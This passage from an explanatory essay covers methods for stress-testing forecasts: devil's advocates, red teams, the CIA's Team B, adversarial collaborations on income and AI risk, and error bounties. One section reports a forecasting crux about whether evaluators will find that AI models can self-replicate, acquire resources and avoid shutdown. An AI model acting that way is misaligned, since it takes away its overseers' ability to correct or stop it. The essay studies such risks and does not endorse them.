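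In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". She adds that a sincere challenge frees others to disagree with the majority, even when the challenger is wrong.

Other research is more favourable to devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier experiments and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not. Schwenk also examined dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates both plans. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques had improved on taking expert advice without staged conflict.

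The comparison in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, may be more useful for checking a model. They gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with sincere criticism, so their findings don't contradict each other. An office where everyone agrees will probably gain from appointing a devil's advocate, but it shouldn't use one to replace a colleague who really disagrees. Whether the critic is sincere should also matter less for slips than for judgement calls, because a wrong logarithm is an error whoever points it out, but an author can easily dismiss "why not seven months?" from someone who would have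 chosen four too.

### The Red Team Challenge

In 2020 Nicholas Coles, Ruben Arslan, Leo Tiokhin and Daniël Lakens tried out a paid red team on a psychology manuscript that Coles and three co-authors were ready to submit. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) report in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that 22 people expressed interest. The organisers randomly selected five with different kinds of expertise, including statistics, research design and the reproducibility of the code. Each received $200, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to find errors in any part of the project. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for each critical error.

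The five submitted 107 reports. Arslan, the neutral arbiter, read them along with the authors' responses and ruled that they contained 18 separate critical issues, though most of these were minor. He valued each major issue, one that might invalidate the paper's inferences, at $100 in donations, each minor problem with reproducing the calculations at $20, and each other minor issue at $10. The donations totaled $660 and five issues were major, so the rest must have been three reproducibility problems and ten issues that the authors could fix without much work.

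Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, something the experimenters did to participants to measure its effect. The others were a weak calculation of how many participants the study needed, a misreported statistical test, and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors delayed submitting the paper and began a new study to deal with some of the problems.

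Correcting the misreported test would only have improved the write-up, but the limitations of the manipulation concerned a choice the authors had made before they collected any data. A red team told to look for problems everywhere found those limitations. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that the method is feasible. They are right not to claim more, because they had one manuscript, no comparison with ordinary peer review, and an author who had helped set up the project and wanted criticism.

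### Team B

If sincere critics are more stimulating than people assigned to disagree, an organisation could fill its red team with people who already think it is wrong, as the CIA did in 1976.

Every year, American intelligence agencies wrote a joint estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and other public figures, thought these estimates were too low. In August 1975 it proposed that outsiders analyse the same data. William Colby, then the CIA's director, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. Two panels studied technical questions about air defence and missile accuracy. A third, on Soviet objectives, became known as Team B.

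Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third panel. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) recalls asking whether he should act as a judge or an advocate, and being told to "make as strong a case as you can" if he disagreed with the official estimate. He chose two people from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed nine of his own, seven of whom the agency accepted. Team B stated the basis for the selection openly in the introduction to its *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which describes the members as analysts known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

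Team B mainly accused the estimators of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. It said they supposed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, wanted nuclear weapons only to deter an attack. Team B argued that Soviet military writing and the scale of the build-up pointed to a plan to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B also thought the estimators sometimes played down the Soviet build-up because of what it meant for arms talks, though it attributed this mainly to an "understandable awareness" of the political stakes and not to deliberate slanting. Part of its evidence was that the estimators usually hedged their long-range forecasts, yet flatly gave the Soviet navy little chance of learning to find American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B suggested that readers might suspect a wish to protect the American submarine programme.

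That was a good question, but the flat forecast turned out to be right. Team B's own reasoning on the subject was much worse. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of detecting submarines without sound, and American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, so that finding nothing also counted as evidence of a threat.

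Later records make it possible to score both sides. Most of the outcomes below come from the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective by Raymond Garthoff, who thought nearly all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. The figures on replacement come from the CIA's 1989 evaluation of its own forecasts.

| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970 | Official estimators, 1964 | 1,371 |
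| Over 90% of Soviet long-range missiles and bombers replaced between 1975 and 1985 | Official estimators, 1975 | Under 60% |
| Little chance of finding American missile submarines within ten years | Official estimators, 1975 | Correct |
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Team B, 1976 | 235 |
| Civilian economic needs unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces | Team B, 1976 | Military spending grew by about 2% a year from 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases |

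The first row shows that Team B had a real failure to explain. The official estimators had badly underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, partly because they assumed that a modest deterrent would satisfy Moscow. But the CIA's evaluation found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its forces. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes Team B as the turning point between estimates that were too low and estimates that were too high, though on this measure, at least, the overestimates began two years before Team B existed.

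The evidence about Soviet intentions is more mixed. Team B was partly right about what the Soviets wanted but mostly wrong about their reasons. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the officials confirm that Moscow sought superiority in missile numbers, but say it did so because it believed the United States was trying to stay ahead. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American estimates had claimed. He also found strong signs that the Soviet Union had never tried to acquire the ability to win by striking first.

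Team B exposed an assumption in the official estimates but introduced several of its own. Neither side judged the Soviet economy well. The CIA later admitted that its projections had given economic difficulties little weight, and Team B had attacked the estimators for considering them at all.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978), in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, concluded that the choice of Team B's members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed, arguing that the exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who doubted them. He's right that a red team need not be balanced, but then somebody has to attack its claims just as hard. The CIA sent junior analysts to argue with Team B's generals and senior officials, and by Pipes's account a question left one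 of the analysts speechless. The committee thought the two technical panels had gone much better, with real give-and-take. Their narrower questions probably helped, since evidence can settle a dispute about a missile's accuracy more easily than one about a government's ambitions.

Pipes complained that people discussed his team's motives and never asked whether its main conclusion was true. He had a point, because the committee expressly declined to judge which side's estimates were correct.

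### What to ask a red team for

The owner of a forecasting model could ask a red team for a list of faults. This works well for finding careless mistakes, but a long list can hide the few faults that matter, as nearly happened with the 107 reports in the Red Team Challenge. The owner could instead ask for the strongest rival model, which is roughly what Team B supplied. A rival model shows that another answer is possible, but it usually changes many assumptions at once, so readers cannot tell which assumptions matter and have reason to doubt both models.

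A third request is for the smallest change that reverses the conclusion. Suppose the author of the toy timeline model uses a doubling time of four months, gets 3.7 years, and concludes that AI will reach the 2,000-hour milestone within five years. The red team looks for whatever pushes the date past five years, which happens when:

doubling time in months × number of doublings > 60

With 11 doublings, the doubling time must exceed about 5.5 months. With a four-month doubling time, the milestone must be more than 15 doublings away. The red team can increase the number of doublings by raising the milestone or lowering the starting horizon.

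| Single change | Author's value | Value that gives five years | Slowest value with a case behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4 months | 5.5 months | 6.4 months, METR's trend since 2019 |
| Milestone | 2,000 hours | About 33,000 hours | 20,000 hours, a ten-year project |
| Starting horizon | 1 hour | 3.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes, if maintainers set the pace |
| Length of each doubling | Constant | Each 6% longer than the last | A curve that levels off |

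The last column is needed because the raw sizes of the changes are not comparable. A 37% rise in the doubling time is well within the range that METR's data support. The milestone would have to be raised to a project of more than 16 years, which few people would defend. The most extreme of METR's comparisons between contractors and maintainers only just supports the required change in the starting horizon.

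Smaller changes are enough when combined. A doubling time of five months and a milestone of 4,096 hours, about two years of work, give exactly five years.

The slowdown is the most troubling change. Like the accelerating version of the toy model, it would barely show in a year of new data, with the horizon at about 7.2 hours instead of 8.

This request also avoids much of the trouble with role-playing. Red-team members will get the same 5.5 whether they privately think a four-month doubling time is right or absurd, and the author can check the arithmetic without wondering whether the critic is sincere. Readers can see from the result which choice drives the forecast and ask for the reason behind it, though the result can't reveal the author's motive.

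Critics have made searches like this without calling them red-teaming, including Keepin with the IIASA scenarios and Vermeulen and De Jongh with World3. The dispute over Keepin's coal limit shows why the red team and the author should agree before the search begins on how to measure the size of a change.

They also need to agree on the conclusion under attack. If the author had claimed only that AI would reach the milestone within ten years, the first three rows of the table could not have overturned that claim, because the toy model gives 9.9 years even with the slowest value in all three. An author who expects a red team may therefore choose a claim that is hard to overturn but too vague to use, so the person who has to act on the forecast should choose the threshold.

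## Adversarial collaboration between opposing forecasters

A model's owner can agree terms with a red team and still ignore what it finds. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the test together and put both their names to the result, which makes it harder to dismiss. Knowledge at Wharton credits the idea to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe rules that amount to this:

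1. Each side shows that it can describe the other's view fairly.
2. The two sides agree on what they dispute and what kind of evidence would bear on it.
3. Before anyone sees that evidence, each side says which results would move it towards the other's position.
4. A neutral umpire often enforces the rules.

The commitment in step 3 is meant to stop people from reinterpreting a result once they know it. Suppose one forecaster uses a four-month doubling time in the toy model and another uses seven months. If the time horizon is one hour today, they expect it to be 8 hours and 3.3 hours, respectively, in a year. If it turns out to be 5 hours, the first can attribute the result to a temporary slowdown and the second to a temporary speed-up. They could instead agree today that anything above 5.1 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, counts in favour of four months and anything below it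 in favour of seven. They would also need to fix the tasks, the success rate and the curve-fitting method, since any of these could change which forecast the result favours. Agreeing on these is easier now, while neither forecaster knows which choices will favour them.

Scientists can make the commitment public by preregistering it, which means filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) describes two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants in total. They tested three hypotheses about how political ideology relates to people's willingness to change their beliefs.

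### Income and happiness

Kahneman applied the method to one of his own findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used over a million real-time reports of people's feelings and found no plateau. Each doubling of income added about the same amount of happiness.

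In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth and Kahneman, with Barbara Mellers as third author, reanalysed Killingsworth's data and traced the conflict to the choice of measurement and model. Killingsworth had used a continuous scale, while Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, which gave people who already answered yes no way to report being happier.

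Suppose three people score 40, 65 and 80 out of 100 for happiness, and anyone above 50 says yes when asked if they are happy. Their incomes double, and their scores become 40, 70 and 90. The average rises from 62 to 67, but a yes-or-no survey shows a plateau because the same two people still say yes. Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness, although they called it happiness.

Killingsworth had assumed that one curve described everyone. In his own data, happiness among the least happy 20% stopped rising with income at about $100,000. It rose steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. These opposite bends helped produce the straight line in the overall average.

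Killingsworth and colleagues blame both mistakes on standard practices in social science, so a reviewer going item by item would probably have accepted them. The collaboration exposed the mistakes because each side had to explain the other's result as well as its own. It also had two advantages that forecasters lack: existing data could settle the question, and both sides could keep part of their original claim once it was settled.

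### The collaboration on AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tried adversarial collaboration on a question with no such data. In 2022 it had run a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other.

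In April and May 2023, the institute therefore brought together a smaller group of 22 people for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. It paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on a forum and in fortnightly one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

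The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Arguments made during the project explain little of these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4.

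The participants did find out where they disagreed. These are the group medians:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World output jumps more than 15% above its previous peak in one year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
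| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would become dangerous and whether people would keep control of it. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other. Across the two groups, ten people thought explosive growth would raise the chance of catastrophe and eight thought it would lower it, since such growth might mean people had learned to control powerful AI.

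### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of catastrophe. Most of these questions had to resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute collected forecasts on 37 questions, allowing about ten minutes each for 33 and an hour each for the other four.

For each crux C, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely catastrophe U would be if it happened. The institute worked out the forecast for the case where C did not happen, and then calculated how much a person could expect to learn from the answer:

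value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures how far the new forecast p is from the old forecast q. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the probability of a crux at 35%. If the crux happens, she will move her forecast of catastrophe to 28%, so she must lower it to 15.7% if the crux doesn't happen to be consistent. With logarithms to base ten, her score is 0.0045, about 2% of what she would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A score of this size was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

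A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer an answer should bring two people. The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated the score for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. This was the middle pair, under the aliases the institute gave them:

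| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the institute combined these into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of one point, or about 4.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.22 points, or 5.35%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and appear to have applied the resulting percentage to the ordinary gap. By either calculation, the best crux would close about a twentieth of the disagreement.

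Even that small gain depends on whose probability for the crux is used. Yael's 22.9% forecast is already the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by her 31.5% probability for the crux. Since Blake's forecast hardly changes either way, Yael should expect no narrowing of the gap. The narrowing appears only when Blake's lower probability for the crux gets some weight. More generally, if two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect its answer to reduce the gap between them in percentage points. A good crux therefore requires them to disagree about the near future as well as the distant future.

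Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would not affect their forecasts.

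### What has happened to the cruxes

Another question was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17-million-line proof with several checking programs.

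The question's terms required a panel from Open Philanthropy to judge that AI had identified the key pieces of the solution. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A panel would probably answer yes.

This should change almost nothing, according to the participants' own forecasts. The median concerned participant had put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it did not. The median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Participants had spent about ten minutes on the question, and may not have imagined that AI would solve such a problem as early as 2026.

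A 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that AI had since achieved. This weakens one of the sceptics' main arguments, that AI dangerous enough to cause human extinction would probably not arrive by 2100. It has less bearing on whether such systems would want to harm people, which the two groups also disputed.

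The institute still describes applying adversarial collaboration to AI as part of its work. It published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Mellers and Tetlock have also tried using AI to help opponents work together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) applies this approach to a dispute in psychology.

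### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two camps of AI forecasters tried a less formal collaboration in 2025. The AI 2027 team at AI Futures expects AI to transform the world within a decade, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. In July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

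They turned this failure into a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, drafted it. Both camps expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, but neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, but Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

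Because the two camps agree about the near future, events are unlikely to settle their argument soon. If both give an event the same odds, neither can expect its outcome to bring them closer. The authors seem to have recognised this problem, since they wrote that they were working together on measurements that would distinguish the two futures early.

Opposing forecasters can also make the same mistake. Both camps expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". The Riemann proof makes that forecast look much too cautious, though it doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because Alpöge guided the work.

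The statement also lacks most of the defining features of an adversarial collaboration. It includes no test, and nobody commits to conceding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had already argued that middle ground between the two views is hard to find and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

### One model with two sets of numbers

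The joint statement contains no shared model, and the institute's study collected probabilities without building one. Carlsmith and the superforecasters assigned different probabilities to the same six premises, but Carlsmith alone had chosen the premises. Opponents who built a model together would have to agree on its structure or include a switch for each structural choice they dispute.

The toy model shows what they could learn. Earlier, one author who wanted an early date got 1.8 years, and another who wanted a late date got 9.7. They differ on four choices. Suppose each author in turn adopts one of the other's choices and keeps the remaining three:

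| Choice borrowed from the other author | Early forecast becomes | Late forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 9.7 years |
| Doubling time (4 or 7 months) | 3.2 years | 5.5 years |
| Milestone (167 or 20,000 hours) | 2.6 years | 5.7 years |
| Starting horizon (1 hour or 12 minutes) | 2.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Whether doublings get quicker | 2.5 years | 4.8 years |

The early forecast is most sensitive to the doubling time, and the late one to whether progress accelerates. Each author can now see which of the other's arguments deserves the most attention. No single concession makes the forecasts agree, so a debate about one choice at a time could go on for years without resolving the difference.

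AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* suggests some parameters that the two AI camps could set differently in a shared model. It disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. The model could therefore include a delay between invention and use, and a cap on how much automated research speeds up progress. If each camp entered its values before seeing the resulting date, it would be harder to choose values that produce a preferred date. But swapping values would not reveal an assumption that both camps had built into the model's structure.

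### Honest differences

The institute's participants argued for eight weeks and barely changed their views. They could summarise each other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated thinking as one possible explanation.

But honest people can stay just as far apart. Suppose both groups agree that a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. By the rules of probability, the concerned group should move from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, although both groups have updated correctly. To bring the sceptics to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

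The two groups disagree because they start from different places. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both starting points are reasonable, and nothing that happens by 2030 will directly test the choice between them. Persistent disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster had an ulterior motive, though a forecaster could still have picked a starting point for the answer it gives.

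Broken commitments would be better evidence. If a sceptic says that a finding by METR would raise his forecast tenfold, but explains the finding away when it comes, readers have reason to ask why. Even then, he may have misjudged how he would react. The concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started paying attention. When asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters of increasing size, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's.

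The study's design also makes such commitments hard to enforce. Participants appear under aliases, so outsiders can't hold a named person to a forecast. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants, and was to supply the panels to rule on several questions, including whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Panels with no connection to either side would have been better.

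## Bounties and prizes for finding errors

An error bounty needs only a published model, written terms and a sponsor willing to pay for each valid find, while an adversarial collaboration needs opponents who will spend weeks on each other's arguments.

Suppose the author of the toy timeline model offers a $500 bounty for any mistake that moves her forecast by more than six months. She pays only if somebody finds one, but she would have to pay a reviewer even if he found nothing. If she instead offered a prize for the best critique, she would have to pay the winner even if every entry were weak, and she would pay only one person even if ten entries were good. In a bet, the critic would risk his own money, and neither could collect until AI reached the milestone or missed the date.

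Because the sponsor pays for each error found, someone has to decide whether each claimed error is real. The author can confirm a wrong logarithm in a minute, but can't use the bounty's terms to decide whether four months is the wrong doubling time. Readers who want the money will therefore look for wrong formulas rather than questionable assumptions.

Ruben Arslan, the arbiter in the Red Team Challenge, built this difference into the prices of a bounty on his own research. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, set aside €2,500 and offered these rewards, among others:

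| What the reader finds | Reward |
|---|---|
| A typing error | A beer |
| An omission, such as a reasonable control variable, that would substantially alter the estimates | €20 |
| A coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| A better statistical model that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| A coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| A coding error that changes the main conclusion | €400 |

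Reporting a coding error that changes a conclusion earns twice as much as proposing a better model that does the same. Arslan says he set the prices partly according to which faults he thinks people can establish objectively, because he wanted to avoid long arguments over payment.

If Reinhart and Rogoff had offered these terms for their paper on debt, a critic would have earned €50 for finding the spreadsheet error, because correcting it alone left growth at high debt close to zero. Weighting countries equally had a much larger effect. To claim €100 for that, a critic would have had to persuade them that another weighting was better, which they never accepted.

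### What a searcher can expect to earn

A bounty hunter's expected pay is easy to work out:

expected hourly pay = chance of a payout × reward ÷ hours of work

Someone who spends 40 hours on a 30% chance of winning $500 earns an average of $3.75 an hour. To raise that to $50 an hour, the sponsor would have to offer nearly $6,700.

The 30% combines the chance of finding a real fault with the chance that the judge accepts it. If those chances are 60% and 50%, a judge who accepted every real fault would double the expected pay to $7.50 an hour. Looking for slips may pay better even with a lower chance of winning. Someone who spends four hours checking formulas for a 10% chance of $500 can expect $12.50 an hour.

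The calculation is very different for someone who has already noticed a fault. If writing it up takes two hours and the judge has a 50% chance of accepting it, the expected pay is $125 an hour. A small bounty is a cheap way to collect faults people already know about, but it gives little reason to start a long search.

People who search for errors for such a small reward probably have other reasons, such as curiosity or dislike of the forecast. If most of them think the toy model's date is too early, they will tend to look for mistakes that make it too early. Correcting those mistakes would push the date later, even if the model had just as many that make it too late.

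AI agents can cut the hours it takes to search for errors and so make small rewards worth pursuing, but the sponsor then has to judge everything the agents report.

### Larger rewards at Google

Software companies have the most experience with bounties, and Google's programme for security flaws offers good evidence on the effect of higher rewards. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, while leaving rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

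The number of flaws found rose by about 13 a month. Given the rise in the average payout, this implies that doubling rewards brings in only about 20% more flaws. The effect was far larger for top-tier flaws and the best reports. Outsiders went from finding one top-tier flaw every three months to more than three a month, and reports that Google's staff marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 5.7.

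The number of newcomers did not rise significantly, but a small group of very productive ones joined. Existing participants found more of the valuable flaws than before, which suggests that the new rewards redirected their effort.

The top-tier figures are based on only about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and Wang and colleagues had trouble separating its effect from that of the change. Still, the pattern suggests that a sponsor should spend most of the money on the most important mistakes and focus more on attracting a few experts than a crowd.

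Google can do this because it publishes a table of targets and has staff who can test whether an attack works. Even so, most reports it receives describe no flaw that needs fixing. A forecaster could similarly pay ten times as much for an error that reverses the conclusion as for one that does not. Raising the reward for finding an unreasonable assumption would make people argue harder about assumptions, but it would not make the arguments easier to judge.

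### The ERROR project

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, wanted to bring bounties to published science. He points to Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error, which came to light only because a student tried to reproduce their results for a class. The page for his project, the University of Bern's *ERROR*, lists funding of 250,000 Swiss francs for the four years from February 2024. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, includes among the project's main goals measuring whether paying people to find errors is worth the cost.

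ERROR combines a bounty with a commissioned review. Its team chooses influential papers, mostly in psychology, recruits a reviewer for each, and judges how serious the reported errors are. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), reviewers receive up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 that grows with the seriousness of the errors they find. The fee removes most of the reviewer's financial risk. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

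ERROR needs authors to agree to a review, partly because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, and authors had agreed to reviews of 17. An author who suspects a serious mistake has a reason to ignore the invitation, so the papers ERROR reviews may well be sounder than the ones it cannot.

Reviewers are also scarce. They need more technical skill than many authors have, and they must have no conflict of interest. Those who qualify are often doctoral students or junior researchers, who could damage their careers by finding fault with a senior colleague's work. Ian Hussey, one of the project's leaders, began teaching a course on error detection in 2023 to train more reviewers.

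The ERROR team planned about 100 reviews in four years. In a letter printed in *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Elson reported four completed reviews, one of which found a major error. At that pace, the project would finish about 11 by the time its funding ends.

The first review covered a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to measure people's ability to hold back a response. Wessel had known Elson since college and helped choose which of his own papers to submit. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, focused on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked a tenth of them. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that he found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes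 but also introduced some new ones.

Poldrack told The Transmitter that he was checking whether Wessel had correctly done what he set out to do, not looking for problems with the design or interpretation. Such a check would not examine most judgement calls.

The major error was in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues that linked police killings to regional racial bias. ERROR (2025) concluded that the error affected a core conclusion and recommended that the authors seek a correction. The project shared a comment from a researcher who thought it sounded like a common mistake, dividing the outcome by population to try to control for population. If so, the reviewer had caught a poor choice of method, which is harder to spot than a typing error but which a statistician could still show to be wrong.

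An anonymous commenter on Gelman's blog worried that authors might plant mistakes and split the reward with a friend. Arslan, who helps lead ERROR, replied that authors can neither nominate their own papers nor choose their reviewers. Elson added that planting an error in the hope that the paper would become influential years later was a poor way to earn a few thousand francs.

### GiveWell's models

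GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, uses spreadsheet models to predict how much good a donation will do. In July 2022 Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute published an uninvited critique of its model of deworming (treating people for parasitic worms). They argued that the model should have the long-term benefits decay over time, whereas GiveWell had assumed they stayed constant.

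If a benefit lasts 40 years, decay of 1% a year cuts the total by 17%, and 2% a year cuts it by 31%. In December 2022, GiveWell's best guess was that the critique would lower its estimate for deworming by 10% to 30%, and that an earlier correction would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000, although it had promised no reward.

The critique also helped inspire a public contest, in which GiveWell (2022) asked for mistakes or weaknesses in its existing models that would change an estimate by roughly 10% or more. GiveWell excluded arguments that rested only on intuition, and its own researchers judged the entries. Isabel Arjmand of GiveWell said in the comments on *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest* that it wanted critiques that were "relatively straightforward for us to evaluate".

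The contest combined a bounty with prizes. GiveWell promised $500 to each of the first 50 entries that met its conditions without winning anything larger. It received 49 entries and paid all of them:

| Award | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Honourable mention | 8 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Participation | 39 | $500 | $19,500 |

Entries earned about $2,000 on average, or $50 an hour for 40 hours of work. Entrants could not have known the average beforehand, but even the $500 minimum came to $12.50 an hour.

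One first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of the water chlorination model. GiveWell expected it to change the estimate for one programme by very roughly 5% to 10%, which is at or below the contest's threshold. The other went to Noah Haber, who argued that choosing programmes by their estimated value favours those with uncertain estimates, because some look good only by luck. GiveWell could not yet say how this would affect any particular programme. It expected the contest to shift some money between programmes, but probably not to add or remove any recommended charity.

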